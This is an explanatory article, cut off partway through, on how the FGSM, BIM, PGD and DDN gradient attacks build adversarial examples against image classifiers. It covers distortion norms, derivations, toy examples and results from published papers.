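# FGSM, BIM, PGD and DDN: how four gradient attacks construct adversarial examples and why their distortions differ

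## What is an adversarial example, and how is its distortion measured?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and deliberately so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of a curly-coated retriever that an image classifier labels correctly, and a slightly altered copy that the same classifier labels a microwave. The change added to the original is the perturbation, written δ, and its size is the distortion. Four widely used attacks compute the perturbation from the classifier's derivatives: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the basic iterative method (BIM), projected gradient descent (PGD) and the decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN). They differ in how much distortion they cause and how often they succeed.

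The US National Institute of Standards and Technology traces adversarial examples to work from 2004 on the linear classifiers in spam filters, before modern neural networks (NIST, 2025). In 2013, Christian Szegedy's and Battista Biggio's groups independently used gradients to construct them, and Szegedy's group coined the name. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning classifies them as evasion attacks, which alter the inputs of a trained model, unlike poisoning attacks, which interfere with training.

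### The classifier, its loss and the input gradient

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values, x, and returns a probability for each class. A grey-scale image has one value per pixel and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. In the standard description, used in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), the network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

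Most experiments on these attacks use images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits from 0 to 9 at 28 × 28 pixels, so each input is a list of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck, at 32 × 32 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so an input is 3,072 numbers. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and experimenters crop or rescale them to fit the network. Inception v3, which Rony's group attacked, takes 299 × 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers.

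The usual measure of a classifier's error on a single image is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true label y:

J(x, y) = −log P(y | x)

If the network gives the true label a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If the probability is 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower this loss, while a gradient attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image, usually to raise the loss.

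A gradient attack needs the input gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value. It computes this by backpropagation. A forward pass computes the output of every layer and then the loss, and a backward pass applies the chain rule one layer at a time from the loss towards the input. Training uses the same procedure to get the derivatives with respect to the weights, but an attack continues the calculation through the first layer to the pixels. One backward pass yields all 268,203 derivatives for an Inception v3 image. Estimating them by changing each pixel value separately and recomputing the loss would take 268,203 extra forward passes.

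A toy classifier with three pixels and two classes illustrates the input gradient. The score for the true class is z = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃, and the probability of that class is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For the image (0.6, 0.2, 0.4), the score is 1.4, the probability is 0.80 and the loss is 0.220. The input gradient is (−0.40, 0.20, −0.20), so darkening the first pixel raises the loss twice as fast as brightening the second. These rates are exact only for tiny changes. Lowering the first pixel by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.043, compared with the 0.040 calculated from the gradient. The difference can be much larger in a deep network.

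### Access and goals

Computing the input gradient this way requires white-box access, which is full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and weights. Few real attackers have this access, but researchers assume it because, as NIST explains, it lets them test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs to the target and observe its outputs, but can run a white-box attack on a substitute model and hope that the resulting example also fools the target.

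An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a label the attacker chose in advance, such as "microwave". The targeted version of a gradient attack lowers the loss for the chosen label instead of raising the loss for the true one. Targeted attacks are harder, and on ImageNet they can be much harder. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu et al., 2019) notes that an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only change the label from Siberian husky to Alaskan malamute, which is easy to achieve and does little harm.

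### Norms and pixel scales

A norm reduces a whole perturbation to a single number. Two norms dominate this literature:

L∞: ‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, …, |δₙ|)

L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²)

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, however many values change. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, so every change adds to it. In a three-pixel image, the perturbation (3, −4, 0) has an L∞ norm of 4 and an L2 norm of √(9 + 16) = 5. The perturbation (4, −4, 4) has the same L∞ norm, but its L2 norm is √48 ≈ 6.9.

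The numbers in that example are grey levels. An ordinary digital image stores each pixel value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Most papers divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1, and both norms shrink by the same factor. One grey level becomes 1/255, or about 0.0039, and the perturbation (3, −4, 0) has an L2 norm of 0.0196. The budget, written ε, is the largest distortion an attack may use. The most common L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, about 0.031, which lets every pixel value change by up to eight grey levels.

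A decimal value of ε can mislead readers when the pixel scale is missing. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used ε = 0.007 for its well-known adversarial panda, which corresponded to one grey level after the network converted pixels to real numbers. In the settings of *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness tests, 0.007 stands for 2/255, or two grey levels.

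Neither norm fully captures what people see. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) asked participants to strengthen a change to a picture until they could just notice it, and analysed 42 participants' answers. On a picture of a cat, the median participant noticed a change to a 101 × 101 pixel square at an L∞ distortion of 12 grey levels, but a change to an 8 × 12 rectangle only at 35. L2 did no better, since on a picture of a macaw, participants noticed a perturbation from PGD at an L2 norm of about 4.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, but a shift of every pixel value by the same amount only at 17.3. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that a slight rotation is almost invisible yet large in either norm.

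Even a perturbation within the standard budget can change what a picture appears to show. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked a robustly trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 and showed people the images that fooled it. They estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. Their human study was small, and the figure may not apply to larger pictures or ordinary networks. Still, a norm limit is best treated as a convenient approximation of whether a picture looks the same to people.

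### Two optimisation problems

An attacker wants a high loss and a small perturbation, but keeping the perturbation small limits how high the loss can go. Gradient attacks therefore fix one and optimise the other. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) sorts them into two families according to which one they fix.

A fixed-budget attack looks for the highest loss within a given distortion:

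maximise J(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

FGSM, BIM and PGD are attacks of this type. The second condition keeps every pixel value in the valid range. The objective does not favor perturbations smaller than ε, and even the highest loss within the budget may be too low to change the label.

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that produces an error:

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to argmaxⱼ P(j | x + δ) ≠ y and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

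Here argmaxⱼ gives the class j with the highest probability, which is the predicted label. DDN belongs to this family and uses the L2 norm. There is no budget, so the search determines the distortion.

The minimum-norm problem is harder than the fixed-budget problem because of its constraint. In the fixed-budget problem, an attack can easily repair a perturbation that exceeds the limit by projecting it, or moving it to the nearest allowed point. For L∞, projection clips each component of δ to [−ε, ε]. For L2, it multiplies δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ whenever its length exceeds ε. An attack can therefore take a step that raises the loss, project, and repeat.

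The condition that the label be wrong has no comparable shortcut. The edge of the misclassified region is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes, and its shape depends on all the network's weights. Projecting the original image onto the misclassified region would mean finding the nearest misclassified image, which is itself the problem to be solved.

Attacks before DDN, including Carlini and Wagner's, usually replaced the constraint with a penalty. They minimised the norm plus a constant C times a term that measures how far the image is from being misclassified. The image keeps its correct label if C is too small, and the perturbation is larger than necessary if C is too large. Rony and colleagues ran this attack on MNIST and found that the best C varied from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ between images, so the attack has to search for C separately for each image.

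### Success rate, robust accuracy and average distortion

The success rate at budget ε is the share of test inputs for which the attack finds an adversarial example with distortion no greater than ε. Robust accuracy is one minus that share. *AttackBench* counts an image that the network already misclassifies as a success with zero distortion, so robust accuracy at ε = 0 equals clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images. Some experiments attack only images that the network classifies correctly, so their success rate is zero at ε = 0.

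For minimum-norm attacks, researchers usually report the mean or median distortion. Suppose an attack on five images finds adversarial examples at L2 distortions of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6 and fails on the fifth image. With no limit on distortion, its success rate is 80%. With a budget of 0.5, its success rate is 60% and robust accuracy is 40%. The mean distortion over the four successes is 0.3. The median over all five images, with the failure ranked as the largest distortion, is 0.4, which is the smallest budget at which at least half the attacks succeed.

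Rony and colleagues report the mean distortion over successful attacks and the median over all attacks, in which each failure counts as the distance to a uniform grey image. The mean can make a weak attack look better than it is, because the images on which the attack fails are often the ones that need the most distortion, so it should always be reported with the success rate.

Robust accuracy also has a stricter definition, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of image classifiers, notes that computing this share exactly is generally intractable. Any actual attack gives only an upper bound because it may miss adversarial examples, and a weak or badly tuned attack makes a model look more robust than it is. The ranking therefore uses AutoAttack, a combination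 of four attacks, at fixed budgets of 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles the ranking's results for 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. On average, the models correctly classify 87.5% of clean images and 53.4% of images under attack. The most robust model correctly classifies 93.6% of clean images and 75.3% under attack.

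## How does FGSM build an adversarial example in one step?

The fast gradient sign method computes the input gradient once, moves every pixel value by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the loss, and stops. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it in 2014. The attack that Szegedy's group had used a year earlier ran a numerical optimiser repeatedly for every image, and FGSM replaced that search with a formula:

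x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here ∇ₓJ(x, y) is the input gradient, and the sign function changes each positive entry to +1 and each negative entry to −1, and leaves zeros unchanged.

### Deriving the sign step

The formula is the exact solution to a simplified fixed-budget problem. Write g for the input gradient at the original image. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is close to its linear approximation:

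J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ

The first term on the right does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to maximise the sum while keeping every |δᵢ| at or below ε. Because an L∞ limit applies to each pixel value separately, the attacker can maximise each term on its own. The largest possible value of gᵢδᵢ is ε|gᵢ|, which is reached when δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ). This choice raises the approximate loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), which is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient.

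FGSM moves a pixel with a tiny derivative as far as the most influential one. Moving every pixel by ε does not increase the L∞ distortion, which is already ε once a single pixel has moved that far.

Some pixels may end up below 0 or above 1, and clipping returns them to the valid range. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) describes clipping as an optional setting in its library of reference attacks, so two FGSM results at the same ε may come from slightly different attacks.

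The three-pixel classifier from the previous section has the score z = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃. At the image (0.6, 0.2, 0.4), its input gradient is (−0.40, 0.20, −0.20). With ε = 0.1, the sign step is (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) and the new image is (0.5, 0.3, 0.3). The score falls from 1.4 to 1.0 and the loss rises from 0.220 to 0.313, slightly more than the 0.300 that the linear approximation predicts. The classifier still labels the image correctly because the score is positive. Raising ε by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.4, so FGSM needs an ε above 0.35 to change the label.

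### The L2 version

Under an L2 limit the pixels share a single allowance, and it pays to spend more of it on the influential ones. Among all perturbations of length ε, the one that points in the same direction as the gradient makes the sum g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ largest:

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

The approximate loss then rises by ε‖g‖₂. Many researchers call this L2 version the fast gradient method, without "sign". The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists it as "Fast Gradient L2". Wiyatno and colleagues list another variant, the fast gradient value method, which uses the gradient without normalising it, so its distortion varies with the size of the gradient.

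On the three-pixel classifier, each step reaches the decision boundary with less distortion than the other when measured in its own norm. The sign step has an L∞ distortion of 0.35 and an L2 distortion of 0.61, while the normalised gradient step has an L∞ distortion of 0.47 and an L2 distortion of 0.57.

BIM and the usual L∞ form of PGD repeat the sign step with a smaller step size α, and DDN repeats the normalised-gradient step.

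### The linear explanation

FGSM came out of a theory by Goodfellow and colleagues, who argued that adversarial examples exist because deep networks are too linear. Szegedy's group had earlier suggested that the networks are so nonlinear that tiny pockets of misclassified images are scattered through image space, like rational numbers among the reals.

The argument behind FGSM starts with a linear score, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, and under an L∞ limit of ε, δ = ε · sign(w) increases it the most. If the weights have an average absolute value of m, the score increases by εmn. This increase grows with the number of inputs n, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

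Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and ε is one grey level, or 1/255. FGSM then moves the score by about 0.0001 with three inputs and by about 10.5 with the 268,203 inputs of an Inception v3 image. If each input of that image instead moved up or down by one grey level at random, most of the contributions would cancel and the score would typically change by about 0.02. A classifier can therefore be stable under random noise but fail under a deliberate perturbation of the same size.

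Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers keep deep networks close to linear because nearly linear networks are easier to train. Their examples included ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, and maxout units, which output the largest of several linear functions. They also plotted a maxout network's logits as they moved one MNIST digit along its FGSM direction. The logits followed straight segments, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples occur only in tiny pockets of input space.

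They found further evidence in the errors that different models share. When a maxout network and a simple softmax classifier both misclassified an adversarial example made on the maxout network, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, a strongly nonlinear model that gives high confidence only near a stored reference point, chose the same label as the maxout network 54.3% of the time when both were wrong.

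### Logistic regression and the 2014 results

For logistic regression, which turns one linear score into a probability for two classes, FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. The loss depends on the image only through the score z = w·x + b. If the true class is the one with the positive score, the loss always rises as z falls, and the gradient has the signs of −w at every image. The sign step therefore lowers z as far as the L∞ limit allows, for any ε. The loss still curves, as the gap between 0.313 and 0.300 in the three-pixel example shows, but no other perturbation within the limit would raise it further. This remains true with clipping, because each pixel still moves as far as it can in the direction that lowers z. With hidden layers or more than two classes, the signs of the gradient can change during the step, so FGSM is no longer guaranteed to find the worst perturbation.

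Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It made errors on 1.6% of the original digits and 99% of the FGSM versions at ε = 0.25. Their results for this and other models were:

| Model | Images | ε | Error under FGSM | Mean confidence in wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Softmax classifier, no hidden layer | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
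| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the networks were small and undefended and the budgets were large. On MNIST, 0.25 is about 64 grey levels, which Goodfellow and colleagues justified by noting that the digits are almost pure black and white and stay easy to read. Their CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 applied to preprocessed data with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it was about a fifth of a standard deviation rather than a tenth of the pixel range, and it cannot be compared directly with today's usual 8/255.

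### What a single step misses

FGSM moves every pixel whose derivative is not exactly zero by the full ε before clipping, however little that pixel affects the output. The L2 distortion is therefore about ε√n, where n is the number of input values. This is 7.0 for an MNIST digit at ε = 0.25 and 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 picture at ε = 8/255. The CIFAR-10 distortion is more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5 that RobustBench uses.

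FGSM also doesn't check whether the label has changed or whether a smaller ε would have been enough. Carlini and Wagner say its designers meant it to be fast rather than to produce minimal perturbations. An attacker can try many values of ε and keep the smallest that works, but all the candidates lie on one line through the original image.

Carlini and Wagner ran this search in targeted attacks, choosing each target label at random. FGSM reached the target for 42% of MNIST images, 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet images, with mean L∞ distortions of 0.26, 0.029 and 0.064 for the successful attempts. Their own iterative L∞ attack always reached the target, with mean distortions of 0.16, 0.013 and 0.006. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, FGSM succeeded on every image at a mean distortion of 0.004, about one grey level, and their attack did no better. Following the initial gradient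 in a straight line is often enough to change an image's class, but is much less reliable for reaching a chosen class.

The linear approximation also gets worse with distance. Its error is the gap between the real loss and the predicted one:

|J(x + δ, y) − J(x, y) − g·δ|

*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses this quantity to measure how far a loss surface departs from a plane. In a smooth network, doubling a small ε doubles the predicted rise in loss but roughly quadruples the error. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) tested the approximation with an L2 version of FGSM and found that predicted and actual logits agreed very closely, but only at small ε. According to *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), some defences that train against the linear approximation shrink even that range, because they bend the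 loss surface so sharply near the training images that the approximation becomes meaningless.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured how far networks depart from linearity. A ReLU network divides image space into regions within which its logits are exactly linear functions of the pixels. Their algorithm finds every region boundary along a straight line, and they ran it on lines from test images to their misclassified FGSM versions. These lines crossed many regions, and in one set of results for ordinarily trained networks, the median FGSM line crossed 1.36 times as many per unit of length as a random line from the same image. Along the FGSM lines, the gradient differed from its starting value by more than 250% on average.

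Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption. Their result rules out a single linear region and makes the predicted size of the change unreliable. But FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so it can still work if the slope changes in size but mostly keeps its direction. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit rose almost linearly between an image and the adversarial example their attack produced, with a correlation above 0.9. A logit can rise this steadily even if the path crosses many linear regions with slightly different slopes.

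The bends matter more at larger distances. In the 2018 survey's ImageNet results, FGSM's error rate stayed between 63% and 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 grey levels, so making the budget 16 times as large barely helped the attack.

### Later work on the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, raised the main objection to the εmn argument. The change in the score grows with n, but so does the score itself, so the ratio between them need not change. They enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, added noise, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Getting 99% of the digits misclassified took an L2 distortion of 4.6 at the smaller size and 31 at the larger. Spread over all the pixels, both amount to a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the larger images were no more vulnerable.

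Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem without adversarial examples. The left half of each image was noise, and the right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the noise, and following its gradient turned the right half from black to white, so an image that changed class also looked like a member of the new class. They proposed that adversarial examples arise when a decision boundary tilts so that it runs close to the data, which it can do without misclassifying ordinary images.

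The 2014 scaling argument depends on how the weights relate to the image. Enlarging a digit repeats the same pattern over more pixels, so the score grows in proportion to n. If the weights are random, most of the terms in w·x cancel and the score grows only with √n, while the sign step still gives every term of w·δ the same sign. The perturbation's effect then grows relative to the score as images get larger. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves a similar result for many standard architectures before training: the L1 norm of the input gradient, which sets the first-order effect of an FGSM step, grows with √n. This is slower than the linear growth in the 2014 argument because standard initialisation uses smaller weights when there are more inputs.

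Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) later proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one gradient step of L2 length about ‖x‖/√n is enough to fool many random two-layer networks. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) extended the result to convolutional networks in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*.

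Their proof uses the linear argument and bounds its error. With high probability, the output's absolute value is at most a constant a, the gradient's length is at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Following the gradient for that distance therefore changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output changes sign and the label flips. A more technical version covers a single step. The theorem requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and a fixed number of layers. It also assumes random weights, so it does not establish that trained networks fail for the same reason.

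Evidence from trained networks for the linear explanation is mixed. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports controlled experiments that support it, but accepts the objection that linear classifiers do not always have adversarial examples. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear regions along the same distance. If linearity were the weakness, those networks should have been easier to fool. The steepness of the loss is a better candidate, since the predicted effect of FGSM is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient, and a perfectly linear function with a gentle slope is hard to attack. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) treats a larger drop in accuracy under FGSM as a sign of a more linear network, but a steeper network would also show a larger drop.

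Researchers still do not agree on why adversarial examples exist. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, call the linear theory foundational but object that it does not easily explain why iterative attacks such as PGD beat FGSM. They propose that adversarial examples exist because the set of images a network confidently assigns to a class is far too large. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they estimate that this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with roughly 20 for natural images of a class, so almost any image lies close to the set for every class. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy, although this correlation does not establish the cause. Their objection about PGD is strong against the idea that the loss is linear throughout the perturbation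 budget, but weaker against the claim that a network can be linear enough near an image for one step to find an error.

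## What does BIM gain by taking many small steps?

The basic iterative method replaces FGSM's single step of size ε with many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the input gradient before each one. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method, which later papers often call iterative FGSM, or I-FGSM.

### The update and the clipping rule

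BIM starts at the original image, x⁽⁰⁾ = x. In each iteration it computes the gradient at the current image, moves every pixel value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clips the result:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Clip{x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y))}

The clipping keeps each pixel value within ε of its original value and inside the valid range. On the 0-to-255 scale, if a pixel started at xᵢ and a step has taken it to v, then

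Clip(v) = min(255, xᵢ + ε, max(0, xᵢ − ε, v))

If a pixel starts at 253, with ε = 4 and α = 1, the inner maximum raises any value below 249 to 249. The outer minimum lowers any value above 255 to 255, because the upper ε limit, 253 + 4 = 257, is outside the valid range. If the gradient is positive for three steps, the pixel moves to 254, then to 255, then to 256, which is clipped to 255. If the gradient then turns negative, the next step moves the pixel back to 254.

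BIM gains nothing from small steps when the score is linear. The gradient's signs never change for the three-pixel classifier from the earlier sections, so four BIM steps of 0.025 end at (0.5, 0.3, 0.3), the same image FGSM produces with ε = 0.1. BIM produces a different image only if at least one of the gradient's signs changes between steps.

A curved score with two pixels shows how this helps. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the changes to the pixels in grey levels, and let the score for the true class be

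z = 3 − δ₁ + ½(δ₂ − 1.4)²

The label is correct while z is positive. Brightening the first pixel always lowers the score, but brightening the second lowers it only up to 1.4 grey levels. At the original image the score is 3.98, and both gradient signs favour brightening. FGSM with ε = 4 brightens both pixels by four levels. The linear approximation predicts a score of −5.62, but the real score is 2.38 and the label survives. Five BIM steps with α = 1 go as follows:

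| Step | δ₁ | δ₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.08 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | −0.82 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | −0.92 |

The change to the second pixel overshoots at step 2, then alternates between one and two grey levels. The label changes at step 4, but BIM runs for a fixed number of steps without checking the label. BIM's final perturbation has the same L∞ distortion as FGSM's, but an L2 distortion of 4.1 instead of 5.7.

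### Step size and number of steps

Kurakin and colleagues set α = 1, so each step changes a pixel value by one grey level. They ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) iterations, which gives 5, 10 and 20 for budgets of 4, 8 and 16. The formula equals 1.25ε up to ε = 16 and ε + 4 above that, so a budget of 32 takes 36 iterations.

A pixel that always moves in the same direction reaches the edge of the budget in ε steps, and the formula always allows at least that many. The spare steps leave a little room to change direction, but each step back uses two iterations, one to move back and one to recover the lost distance. At ε = 16, a pixel can step back twice and still finish at the edge, but at ε = 4 it cannot step back even once. Kurakin and colleagues chose the formula heuristically, to reach the edge with a manageable amount of computation.

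Each iteration needs its own forward and backward pass, as Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) point out in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*. At ε = 16, BIM therefore takes about 20 times as much computation as FGSM, or a million gradient computations for 50,000 images.

Later researchers usually set the step size α as a fraction of the budget ε. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) gives α = ε/T as one option, where T is the number of iterations. A pixel's total change then cannot exceed ε, and it is smaller than ε if even one step goes in the opposite direction. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) mostly used α = 0.15ε for BIM, with 20 iterations in white-box attacks, according to its appendix. A pixel can then move up to 3ε in total, enough to reach one edge of the budget and come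 back almost to the other.

Steps that are too small can make an iterative attack weaker than FGSM. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found this with classifiers for tabular cybersecurity data. Ten steps of 0.01 gave the weakest attack in the test, and the attack overtook FGSM only at step sizes of 0.05 and above. The paper attributes the weakness to clipping, but clipping leaves a value on the edge of the budget, where FGSM would also put it. A simpler explanation at larger budgets is that ten steps of 0.01 can move a value by at most 0.10, which is only a third of a budget of 0.30.

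### Aiming for the least likely class

BIM accepts any wrong label, which on ImageNet is often just a similar breed of dog. To produce more interesting errors, Kurakin and colleagues added a targeted variant, the iterative least-likely-class method. It takes as its target the class to which the network gives the lowest probability on the original image:

y_LL = argminⱼ P(j | x)

It then lowers the loss for that class:

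x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Clip{x⁽ᵗ⁾ − α · sign(∇ₓJ(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y_LL))}

The step size, the number of iterations and the clipping stay the same. In a well-trained network, the least likely class is usually very different from the true one, so a successful attack might make the network classify a dog as an aeroplane. The method never uses the true label.

### The 2016 comparison on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues ran all three attacks on a pretrained Inception v3 network, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and budgets from 2 to 128 grey levels. They measured top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose true label is the most probable class, and top-5 accuracy, the share whose true label is among the five most probable classes.

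Even at the smallest budgets, FGSM halved top-1 accuracy and cut top-5 accuracy by about 40%. Accuracy then stayed roughly level until ε = 32 and slowly fell to almost zero at ε = 128, by which point the noise had also made the pictures unrecognisable to people. BIM fooled the network more often than FGSM at budgets below 48, but it did not improve further at larger budgets.

A companion paper, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), gives exact accuracies for the two iterative attacks on an ordinarily trained Inception v3:

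| Attack | Accuracy | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | top-1 | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| BIM | top-5 | 94.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% | 30.2% | 28.8% |
| Least likely class | top-1 | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Least likely class | top-5 | 94.1% | 49.3% | 18.8% | 7.8% | 4.4% |

The FGSM error rates given earlier correspond to a top-1 accuracy between 31% and 37%, so BIM reduced top-1 accuracy only modestly more than FGSM did. The difference in top-5 accuracy was much larger. In a separate test on 1,000 images at ε = 16, the true label was missing from the top five for 46% of FGSM images and 76% of BIM images. FGSM often pushed the true label only a few places down the ranking.

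The least-likely-class attack did far better than BIM from ε = 4 upwards, even though reaching a chosen class is normally harder than reaching any wrong one. At ε = 2, it left the true label in the top five more often than BIM did, probably because two or three steps are too few to approach such a distant class.

These results are now mainly historical, and BIM's plateau near 26% is not a limit of the algorithm. In 2017, Dong, Liao and colleagues attacked another trained copy of Inception v3 on 1,000 images it classified correctly. At ε = 16, FGSM fooled it on 72.3% of the images and BIM, with ten iterations, on all of them. Dong's group also tried budgets from 1 to 40 with one-grey-level steps, as in 2016. BIM soon reached 100% success, while FGSM's success rate fell at large budgets. On three other ordinarily trained ImageNet networks, FGSM succeeded on 55% to 73% of images and BIM on at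 least 98.6%.

Repeating the step also helps under an L2 limit. Dong, Liao and colleagues replaced the sign step with the normalised-gradient step and attacked six ImageNet networks at once by averaging their logits. The one-step attack succeeded on 47.3% of images and the iterative attack on 99.1%.

### Why the perturbation is finer

FGSM sets every pixel's direction using the gradient at the original image, whereas BIM can reverse a pixel's direction once the first one stops raising the loss, as happened to the second pixel in the example above. Kurakin and colleagues observed that the iterative perturbations at ε = 32 were visibly finer than FGSM's and did not always end at the edge of the budget. This fine structure survived printing and photographing less well than FGSM's perturbations did. *Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers* (2025) also notes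 that BIM does not force the entries of the perturbation to have magnitude ε.

This probably explains why, in the 2016 experiments, BIM stopped improving as ε rose while FGSM's images kept getting worse. A larger ε makes FGSM add more noise. For BIM it only widens the allowed region, and a pixel that has already settled inside the old limits need not change.

Most pixels do still reach the edge, at least on a robust network with a small budget. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, counted them on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, at ε = 8/255. They used PGD, which repeats the same sign step but here began at a random point within the budget:

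| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values at the edge | 31.7% | 52.5% | 74.5% | 78.1% | 83.2% | 85.0% | 86.9% |
| Robust accuracy | 65.5% | 52.8% | 46.7% | 44.9% | 43.8% | 43.4% | 43.2% |

About 13% of the pixel values were still inside the budget after seven steps. Yang and colleagues argue that the sign step works well because it moves so many pixels to the edge of the budget. But which pixels move also matters. Their own alternative, which follows the raw gradient and lets a hidden copy of the perturbation grow past the limit, left only 70.6% at the edge yet lowered robust accuracy slightly further, to 42.9%.

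The table also shows that the gains shrink quickly. The second step lowered robust accuracy by 12.7 percentage points and the seventh by 0.2. Hou and colleagues found a similar pattern inside a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, where they measured how much each layer's output changed from one attack step to the next. In the last layer they list, the first three relative changes were 39%, 20% and 10%. They therefore saved computation by reusing a layer's previous output whenever its input had barely changed.

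### Smaller distortions and harder tests

An attacker can use BIM's extra strength to lower distortion by searching for the smallest budget that works. Dong, Fu and colleagues ran this search for each CIFAR-10 test image and also measured accuracy at the usual budget of 8/255. The table shows four of their eight CIFAR-10 models. Two are adversarially trained, meaning their training included adversarial examples made against them, and one is an ensemble of three networks trained to make diverse predictions.

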